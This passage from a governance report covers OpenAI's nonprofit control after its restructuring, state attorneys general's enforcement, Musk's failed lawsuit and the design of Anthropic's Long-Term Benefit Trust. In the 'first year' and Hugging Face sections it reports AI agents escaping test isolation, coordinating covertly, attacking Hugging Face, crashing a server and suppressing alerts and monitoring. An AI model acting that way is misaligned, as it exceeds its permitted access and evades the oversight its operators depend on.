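The rule on safety decisions is the term that most closely matches a request in the letters. The May letter, which Dorff signed, had asked for a mission-first duty in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the states had OpenAI put a narrower version there. But the states could have had the idea of protecting the mission's priority without the letter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had focused on that priority since her review began in October 2024. Her office also attributes OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Neither her office's account nor the memorandum mentions the letters or any law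 professor.

A lawyer in Jennings's office told the *Financial Times* that the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to help a rival, was "one of the key concessions". The April letter had emphasized that promise, though the Charter was already well known.

### The case that control survived

OpenAI and both attorneys general presented the result as continued nonprofit control. In September, Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would hold "the authority that guides our future". On the day the deal closed, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control". Jennings called the negotiation long and intensive, and said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California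 Attorney General, 2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose.

They have a good case on paper. Some critics measured control by the size of the Foundation's stake. Ebrahim wrote in *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (The Week, 2026) that a 26 percent stake meant the nonprofit's board had given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That treats the Foundation's financial stake as its share of the votes. Press reports put the nonprofit's share of the old business at about 2 percent in 2023, when it had full control. The Foundation can still choose every director of OpenAI Group, and it has far more money than before.

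The agreements also gave the states specific terms to enforce, where before they had a general power to intervene against the charity. The states can expect regular meetings with the company's senior staff and a public report every year. *Not For Private Gain*, which argued that the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission, conceded that the two offices might supervise the company more closely in practice than they had before.

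The nonprofit used to run the business, and now it elects the people who do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the company as "technically" under nonprofit control and quoted Altman saying that a stock market listing was its most likely path. The word "technically" seems fair. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent. The Foundation's legal powers are real, but using them would require directors to overrule decisions that most of them had helped to make.

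### The first year

The best evidence that the committee works came from Musk's trial. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that it had met no resistance. OpenAI has not disclosed why the committee wanted the delays or how long they lasted.

A harder test came that summer, when OpenAI was running hacking evaluations on about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the coalition's September review, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI fixed it and resumed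 cyber evaluations three days later.

Not For Private Gain cites this as a reason to think OpenAI may have broken the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. But the rule binds directors, and nobody has shown that they knew of the June decision or that anyone weighed revenue in making it. It is also not public whether the committee had heard of the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

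Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive in September. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to halt the company's releases. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what resources it reasonably needs from the company, so if the committee lacks staff, the directors could probably fix that themselves.

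The September review rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially breached: the rule on safety decisions, the supply of resources, and the independence of most directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, including the first annual public report, which OpenAI had not published. By the coalition's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, run companies that are OpenAI customers and had joined both boards in July.

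In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission in OpenAI's filings, and quoted Ebrahim's view that it would now be hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The legal change was smaller than it sounded, because the purpose clause in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, on which the memorandum relies, has lacked the word since at least 2020. The more significant loss was the old company's operating agreement, whose mission-first clause did refer to "safe" AGI. OpenAI Group's charter has the nonprofit's mission, without the word. The rule on safety decisions makes up for part of the loss.

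On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board but not the company's. His appointment met Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors be off the company's board. California's wording is slightly different and requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board instead of recruiting someone new. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Even the company's critics treat the requirement as met.

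Those critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026. They found that two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not on the company's board, and concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". If all 11 directors vote, it takes six votes to remove anyone from the company, so those two, Kolter and Christiano, need the support of four of the nine directors who sit on both boards.

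The critics sometimes overstate what OpenAI agreed to. The memorandum does not require the company to put its mission ahead of profit in everything, or specifically require the Foundation to staff the committee. They are more persuasive on conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreements, they write, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo owned shares. This does not prove that the contract was bad, or that D'Angelo had any part in approving it. But OpenAI lists him as an independent director, and under the memorandum the company's own board decides whether an interest like his could compromise his judgment.

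## Who can enforce OpenAI's mission in court

Not For Private Gain can grade OpenAI on its commitments but cannot sue to enforce them. The October 2025 memorandum is an agreement between California and OpenAI's nonprofit, and under American law few people have standing (the right to bring a particular claim) to challenge how a charity uses its assets.

### Who has standing

Suppose a nonprofit bakery exists to train former prisoners, and its directors end the training and let a friend run the shop for profit. The attorney general can sue them. In California, a director who opposed the change can sue too. In the 1964 *Holt* case, the state supreme court allowed a minority of a medical college's trustees to sue the majority. A donor can sometimes sue. The trainees can sue only if they have a special interest, meaning a stake that sets them apart from the general public, and courts rarely find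 one. A customer can't sue but can write to the attorney general.

| Who | Can they usually sue over a charity's purpose? | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Bonta and Jennings |
| Director of the charity | Often | Any of the Foundation's directors |
| Donor | Sometimes | Musk |
| Beneficiary with a special interest | Rarely | Nobody obvious |
| Anyone else | No | Not For Private Gain |

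OpenAI has fewer possible plaintiffs than the bakery because OpenAI's purpose is so broad. All of humanity is supposed to benefit, so it is hard to see who could have a special interest.

Directors' standing to sue could matter more than it has so far. Kolter and Christiano cannot remove an OpenAI Group director without their colleagues' votes, but under the reasoning in *Holt*, either could go to court alone. A judge would first have to decide whether California's rule covers a charity incorporated in Delaware. The Foundation also owns enough of OpenAI Group to sue its directors as a stockholder. The Foundation's board would have to approve the suit, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the board they would be deciding whether to sue.

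Courts disagree about whether donors can sue to enforce the terms of their gifts. In 1997 Connecticut's supreme court refused to let the Carl J. Herzog Foundation sue the University of Bridgeport, which had closed the nursing program that the foundation's scholarships supported, because the foundation had not kept a right to enforce the terms of its gift. In 2001 a New York appeals court let the widow of R. Brinkley Smithers sue a hospital over the alcoholism treatment center he had paid for, even though the attorney general had already settled with the hospital. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000, gives people who create charitable trusts the right to enforce them, but California and Delaware have not adopted it.

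The case for letting more people sue rests on doubts about attorneys general. They may not act, and Frazier thinks they now lack the resources and political will. They may also act badly, as Klick and Sitkoff argued Pennsylvania's officials did over Hershey. When one official decides alone, nobody else can correct either mistake. Those who defend limiting who can sue usually argue that lawsuits use up money people gave for something else, and that private plaintiffs may have motives other than the charity's good. Both sides can cite Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known plaintiff, who was a major donor and also owned a competitor.

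### Musk's case before the trial

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, more than a quarter of the cash it raised as a nonprofit. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a longer one in federal court in August. He also asked Bonta for permission to sue in the state's name, which would have removed any doubt about his standing, but Bonta refused.

Jennings took part in Musk's lawsuit without joining either side. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that she filed a brief telling the court about her own investigation while Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was considering Musk's request to block the restructuring. The judge denied the request in March 2025. She thought it debatable whether Musk's emails with the other founders had created a charitable trust, but she considered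 the possible harm to the public serious and offered him an early trial.

Two main claims reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk claimed that he had given money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had used it to build a business instead. The second was unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained something it would be unfair to let them keep. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

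NDTV Profit reports that three weeks before the trial, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to both attorneys general asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. Kwon also warned that Musk's case could undermine the October agreements they had negotiated. He had a point about the remedy, because Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring the states had accepted. But the agreements did not settle Musk's complaint, which concerned events that began years before the attorneys general agreed in 2025 not to oppose the transaction.

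### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The comparison leaves out that the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and still appoints its directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the nonprofit's board.

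Molo also questioned Brockman about a journal entry in which Brockman had called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk had demanded control, stopped giving when his co-founders refused, tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and sued only after he had started a competitor.

Two law professors, Schizer for Musk and Coates against him, disagreed in their testimony about whether the nonprofit had received a fair price in 2019. The price mattered to the charitable trust claim because a charity that sells its assets too cheaply to investors is giving them part of its property. A ruling on whether the price was fair would have been the first judicial opinion on whether the capped-profit structure treated the charity fairly. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion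 of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

OpenAI's main defense was that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* lists the resulting dates.

| Claim | Time limit | Musk needed a harm after |
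|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 2022 |
| Microsoft's part in the breach | Three years | November 2021 |

Microsoft's cutoff date is different because Musk added the company to the case three months after he filed. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, and Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for it in 2018. Of the major events before the lawsuit, only Microsoft's $10 billion investment in early 2023 came after all three cutoff dates, so Musk had to persuade the jury that the breach happened then, or at least that he learned of it then.

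Musk argued that the 2023 deal had removed OpenAI's profit caps, but Microsoft's return on its investment under that deal was technically still limited. The limit was due to rise every year, and the caps formally ended only with the restructuring. Musk could fairly call such a limit weak, but the loosening of a cap is a less obvious point at which to say a charity was stolen than the creation of a for-profit company.

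Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide whether the claims had come too late, once when OpenAI asked her to dismiss the case and again when it asked for judgment without a trial. Both times she held that the answer depended on disputed facts. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that all the claims had come too late.

The jury's role was only advisory because Musk wanted remedies that judges traditionally decide, such as undoing a transaction. Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding immediately. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her saying there was substantial evidence for the verdict and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

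### What the verdict left open

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, because the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They did not say whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had violated it, or whether Schizer or Coates was right about 2019.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the result when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts" and that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization". The jury made no such finding. Musk's lawyer, Molo, understated the result by calling the time limit a technical defense. The jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. But Molo was right that there is no finding on how the charity was treated.

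Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal would be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers had noted that the timing question was factual. According to IBTimes Australia, the appeal that reached the Ninth Circuit that summer came from xAI, in a separate case about trade secrets. There is no known filing or ruling in an appeal of the charity case.

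The verdict also changes little in the law of standing. Gonzalez Rogers must have accepted, at least provisionally, that a donor in Musk's position could bring the claim, since she let it go to trial. That was a fairly generous view, because he had given his money through an intermediary, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Donors to other charities could cite the case to support their standing, but its more useful lesson for them is the risk of delay. They are often slow to learn how a charity uses their money, and a two- or three-year limit for suing is short for someone like Musk, who left the board in 2018.

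Attorneys general have more time. Section 12596 of the California Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so in principle Bonta could challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029. The verdict does not stop him, since he was not a party. Under the memorandum, he can also still object to the restructuring if OpenAI misled his office or the terms were unfair.

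The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because Musk's lawsuit was producing new evidence about how OpenAI treated its nonprofit status. In the request, which the advocacy group Economic Security Project published, the coalition wanted him to assess whether the Foundation was independent enough to protect its assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anyone can write to an attorney general with such a request. Bonta did take OpenAI to court six months after the verdict, but over a different issue.

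### The states after the attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, state officials demanded documents from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August that cited a section of Alabama's consumer protection law and covered both the OpenAI Foundation and the companies below it.

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of a *Politico* report, noted that a binding agreement he signed with OpenAI the previous year required security commitments. But when he served a subpoena at the start of October, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity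 incidents and did not mention the agreement or OpenAI's charity.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's Department of Justice had served its own subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring. Jennings supervises OpenAI's nonprofit and can enforce Delaware's version of the agreements, so her investigation could lead to a case that Alabama has no power to bring. The subpoena alone does not show that she intends to bring one, because attorneys general also investigate companies that have no charity attached to them.

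On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after removing safeguards that it puts in its public products. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

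Those are losses of control that the company itself reported, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The known incidents outside the company include access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

Bonta brought one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and neither depends on OpenAI having a charitable purpose. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta says unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance because its danger to everyone with a connected computer outweighs its social value.

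He could have brought the same claims against Google. Naming the Foundation does not make them charity-law claims, since he groups it with the company as "OpenAI" throughout his introduction, much as Alabama did in its subpoena. He does not mention the memorandum there.

His central accusation, though, that OpenAI prioritized "growth and rapid development over safety and accountability", is very close to what the memorandum forbids. But a breach of the memorandum's rule on safety decisions would have been harder to prove, because the rule binds only directors. Under the Unfair Competition Law he can point to what OpenAI told the public and what its agents then did. He also doesn't have to explain to a judge why the structure he accepted in 2025 had failed within a year.

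The case could still produce evidence for a later claim about the charity. Not For Private Gain rated the safety rule as potentially breached but lacked proof. Bonta will have that proof if internal documents show that the directors chose speed to protect revenue.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has stonewalled him, answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If his account is accurate, the company has been withholding information from the official who supervises its controlling charity and who negotiated regular meetings with its senior staff to stay informed.

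Bonta is asking for a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a negligible sum for a company valued at $852 billion in May. If each customer who relied on a misleading statement counts as one, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion from each defendant. Any money the Foundation pays would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting, which is one more reason to think the court order matters most to him.

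In response, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that Bonta seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He is right that OpenAI is not alone, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. But this is a better argument for regulating the whole industry than a defense to either claim, because a company does not escape a nuisance suit when others cause the same kind of harm. Pusateri also cited OpenAI's published technical reports and stronger safeguards, which could help persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary.

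Bonta anticipated some of that in the complaint, noting that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI already faced suits from at least eight other states, which allege that its chatbot harmed children and gave dangerous advice. No court had ruled on California's claims when the suit became public, and they remain unproven.

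Private groups have also sued on grounds that do not seem to depend on charity law. A few days before Bonta sued, the consumer organization Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a report on the Russian marketing site Sostav. The nonprofits want the companies to suspend AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems. A claim against all four can hardly rest on OpenAI's mission, because the other three are not controlled by a charity.

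## The design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI's. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board and have no financial stake in the company. A law professor helped draft the trust's terms, and this is the best-documented case of legal scholarship influencing either company.

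### The lawyers and their ideas

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a month after Anthropic announced it. They wrote that they had been the company's outside counsel "in designing and drafting this arrangement" and had worked closely with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman. According to TIME, Feldman was a consultant in the earliest stages, which probably means the period of the committee that preceded the Trust. None of these accounts records who proposed which clause.

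In *The Common Law Corporation*, a 2016 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, John Morley argued that British and American businesses had long used the trust to get most of what a corporation offers, including tradable shares and protection from the owners' personal creditors. Lawyers had built this form of company from ordinary trust law, without legislation.

In the businesses Morley studied, trustees held the enterprise for investors, who were the beneficiaries. At Anthropic, a corporation holds the enterprise and the trustees hold only some of its stock. The Trust therefore replaces a stockholder, while the older trusts replaced the whole company. The general idea that a trust can do organizational work most lawyers would give to a corporation seems to have carried over. This is an inference from Morley's work on both the article and the Trust, since neither the lawyers' account nor Anthropic's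 announcement cites the article.

The Trust also had a recent precedent. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the clothing company, put all the company's voting shares into a purpose trust and gave the nonvoting shares to a nonprofit, as Fried and Reiter note. Patagonia has no outside investors, though, while Anthropic wanted to raise billions of dollars from them. Feldman told *TIME* that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried anything exactly like Anthropic's structure.

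Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. A board that answers only to stockholders serves the public worse as the costs to the public grow, and Anthropic thought AI might impose larger ones than any earlier technology. The public benefit corporation form gave directors no incentive to weigh these costs, the same problem Bebchuk and Tallarita had seen in stakeholder governance. Anthropic tried to create that incentive by changing who elects the directors.

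### A trust with no beneficiaries

The Trust is a purpose trust under § 3556 of Delaware's trust code. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiary to sue, § 3556 lets the people who create one name who may enforce it.

Anthropic's lawyers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a minimum share of its equity for a minimum period, but did not publish either minimum. If the trustees elect directors who hold back a profitable model, these stockholders could claim that the trustees ignored stockholders' interests, which the Trust's purpose includes. If the trustees instead elect directors who never hold anything back, the same stockholders could sue for neglect of humanity's interests, but they would be suing over decisions that had made them richer. The public benefit corporation statute has the same weakness.

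The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects and the public benefit in its charter, the same balance its directors must strike. This probably explains why the lawyers did not create a charitable trust, since a charity's purposes must be public and earning returns for investors is not a public purpose. One reader questioned that choice in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The choice also kept the Trust outside the attorney general's supervision and made it possible to let stockholders rewrite its terms, which a charity could hardly have allowed.

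Anthropic has already changed its stated purpose once. Its first charter, from 2021, committed it to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as Willison (2026) found in the Delaware filings, and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. It isn't clear whether the trustees could block another change. Fried and Reiter list a veto over changes to the public benefit in one table, but write elsewhere that the Trust has no veto rights and that its right to advance notice does not cover such a change.

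### Class T stock

The trustees' formal power over the company comes from Class T stock, which exists only for the Trust. The stock pays no dividends and has no claim on the proceeds if Anthropic is wound up. It lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors, but as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) points out, only directors could dismiss the chief executive.

In 2023 the board had five seats, and the Trust could fill one of them. The Trust would gain a second seat in May 2026, or earlier if Anthropic had raised $5 billion. It would gain a third, and with it a majority, on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic said the gradual transfer offered a chance to correct mistakes. It also supposed that a young company works best with few overseers and needs more checks as its effect on society grows.

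Anthropic raised about $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google, which was much faster than the schedule assumed. As a result, the Trust's right to a board majority took effect that November, two and a half years early. Large investments usually give investors more control over a company, but these sped up the transfer of control to people the investors had not chosen.

Anthropic's charter requires the Trust's consent to any change in the board's size unless the Trust fills at least half the new seats. This prevents stockholders from adding seats to outvote the Trust's directors. When the board grew from five directors to seven, the number chosen by the Trust rose from three to four, the minimum the charter allows without the Trust's consent.

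The trustees get five days' notice of certain major transactions, such as a transfer of half the company's voting power, but can't veto them. Even a board majority is not always enough for the Trust's directors to act alone. Matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors may require the vote of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director whom certain preferred stockholders elect. The Trust's directors would fall just short of 61 percent with three of five seats (60 percent) or four of seven (57 percent). Anthropic added this clause at some point between its 2023 and 2025 charters. If the list includes replacing the chief executive, the Trust's directors would need another director's vote to do it.

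### How the trustees serve

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, compared this arrangement to the board of "a hospital or other commercial nonprofit". Hansmann used "commercial nonprofit" in his 1980 article for organizations funded by sales instead of gifts, but the term is common enough among specialists that the lawyers' use of it is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

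Trustees choose new trustees themselves, which keeps investors out of the choice but leaves nobody outside the Trust to judge the trustees. The lawyers added two checks. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before making an appointment, and each trustee serves a renewable one-year term, so colleagues regularly reconsider one another. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since 2023. A short term makes it easy to drop a trustee who is lazy or captured, but just as easy to drop one who is awkward. When only three trustees are serving, two may be enough to drop the third.

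Trustees cannot judge directors without knowing what the company is doing, so the lawyers gave them a broad right to request information and resources that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit to the Trust. Anthropic could easily refuse a request for a large customer's conversations with Claude, but it would have difficulty using either ground to refuse a request for safety tests on an unreleased model.

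Anthropic also promised, in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2024, to give the trustees the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations and a quarterly report on whether it was following the policy. A policy is a weaker guarantee of information than a contract, since a company can rewrite its policies without asking the Trust.

The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution with narrow powers, whose job is to ensure that Delaware courts resolve any dispute under Delaware law.

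### Three ways to change the Trust

The lawyers wanted the Trust to be hard to undo but still possible to correct, so they provided three ways to make material changes.

1. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
2. The trustees and Anthropic's directors can agree on one, but only until the Trust gains the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.
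3. A supermajority of the stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this the failsafe.

The required supermajority rises over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer adjustments as it gained experience, while the stakes would grow. Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the supermajority was. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published the figures on the blog in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the charter's provisions on the Trust either with a set share of all votes, excluding the Trust's own, or by winning three separate votes.

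| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Either** a share of all votes | 75 percent | 85 percent |
| **Or** all three of these: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75 percent |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50 percent |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75 percent |

Either test would be hard to meet without Anthropic's seven co-founders. The second requires most of their shares. The first fails if holders of more than 15 percent of the votes object. In February 2026 the co-founders together held about 13 percent of the company, a stake worth about $49 billion at a $380 billion valuation. If at least 15 percent of the equity carried no vote, which is plausible given Amazon's and Google's holdings, the co-founders had more than 15 percent of the votes. This estimate assumes that all voting shares counted equally,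 and Anthropic changed its share classes for its public listing later that year.

So investors probably could not have abolished the Trust against the founders' wishes, and the founders could not have done it without investors. The failsafe is most dangerous to the Trust when the two groups agree, which is a concern for anyone who hopes the trustees will restrain Anthropic's own leaders as well as its investors.

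Under the 2024 charter, these changes also needed the approval of 75 percent of the directors. On a board of five that meant four, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken the body that elected them. This protection is strong if it extends beyond the charter to the other documents that define the Trust, but Anthropic has not published one of them, the Trust Agreement, which sets out the trustees' duties and terms. Morley and colleagues wrote that the documents share a single set of amendment processes, which suggests that the same voting thresholds apply. But they also described the failsafe as something stockholders can use on their own, without mentioning the directors. If the Trust Agreement works that way, the directors' vote protects the Class T stock but not the trustees who hold it.

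### The charge that the Trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman made his main objection in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a few weeks before he saw the charter. He argued that the public had no evidence that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a supermajority of stockholders could remove the trustees' powers, the threat alone might deter the trustees from opposing them, and outsiders could not assess that threat without knowing the thresholds. He suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough shares to meet the thresholds. He also thought the secrecy was a bad sign, because publishing a percentage would do Anthropic little harm unless it was embarrassing. His complaint on AI Lab Watch was about disclosure, and he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

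Some of these worries proved smaller than they looked. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told *TIME* that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count toward a supermajority. Stein-Perlman found no major problem in the charter, though he warned that he wasn't qualified to spot a well-hidden one, and he later called its thresholds "super reasonable". Someone independent of Anthropic told him, though he had not verified it, that the clause letting stockholders enforce the Trust was ordinary Delaware practice and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He kept asking Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it and report any serious concerns.

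Anthropic had explained the failsafe in 2023 by calling the Trust an experiment and saying that such things are rarely right on the first try. Morley and his co-authors also called it "a kind of modest experiment". This is a good reason to allow amendments, but a less complete reason for the failsafe. If the lawyers had made a drafting error, or a provision worked badly, the trustees would have every reason to agree to a correction, and the first route would be enough. The failsafe adds something only when the trustees refuse. They might refuse because they are stubborn or captured, and nobody else could then remove them, since they choose their own successors. They might also refuse because they are doing their job. Stockholders cannot reliably tell these cases apart by voting, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

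Fried and Reiter, who call the failsafe a kill switch, think it lowers the risk of a disaster like OpenAI's in November 2023. While that crisis was still going on, investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. One of his reasons was that even directors elected by the Trust owe fiduciary duties to stockholders, which OpenAI's directors did not. That is true, but § 365(b) could easily have protected directors who dismissed a chief executive they no longer trusted. The stronger reason at the time was that the trustees had not yet elected any directors. OpenAI's employees also defeated its board by threatening to leave, and nothing in the Trust's published terms would protect Anthropic's directors from the same threat.

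### The directors the trustees elected

The trustees gained their rights ahead of schedule and were slow to use them.

| Seats the Trust could fill | Latest date for the right | Right took effect | A new director used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023 | 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 |
| Two of five | May 2026 | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| Three of five | May 2027 | November 2024 | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026, on a board of seven |

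Anthropic had planned for the first election to take place in autumn 2023. Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined the board about eight months late, just after Stein-Perlman had publicly asked whether the election had happened. One reader who replied suspected that Anthropic had timed the announcement to avoid bad publicity, but guessed that the appointment itself had been under way for some time. Another attributed the timing to coincidence or to questions inside the company. Anthropic also announced that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with AI risk, was leaving the board, so it stayed at four members.

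Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society. Narasimhan runs Novartis, a drug company used to having regulators examine its products before they can be sold.

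When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The trustees could have had a majority 17 months earlier, but the company still met the four-year deadline it had promised in 2023. The fourth member of the majority was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, whose brother Dario is chief executive. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post believed that she had held a seat elected by common stockholders until it passed to the Trust in November 2024, and that the trustees had never replaced her. Fried and Reiter also count her among the Trust's four directors. Keeping a member of management is weaker evidence of independence than choosing an outsider, though the trustees may well have thought her the best person for the seat.

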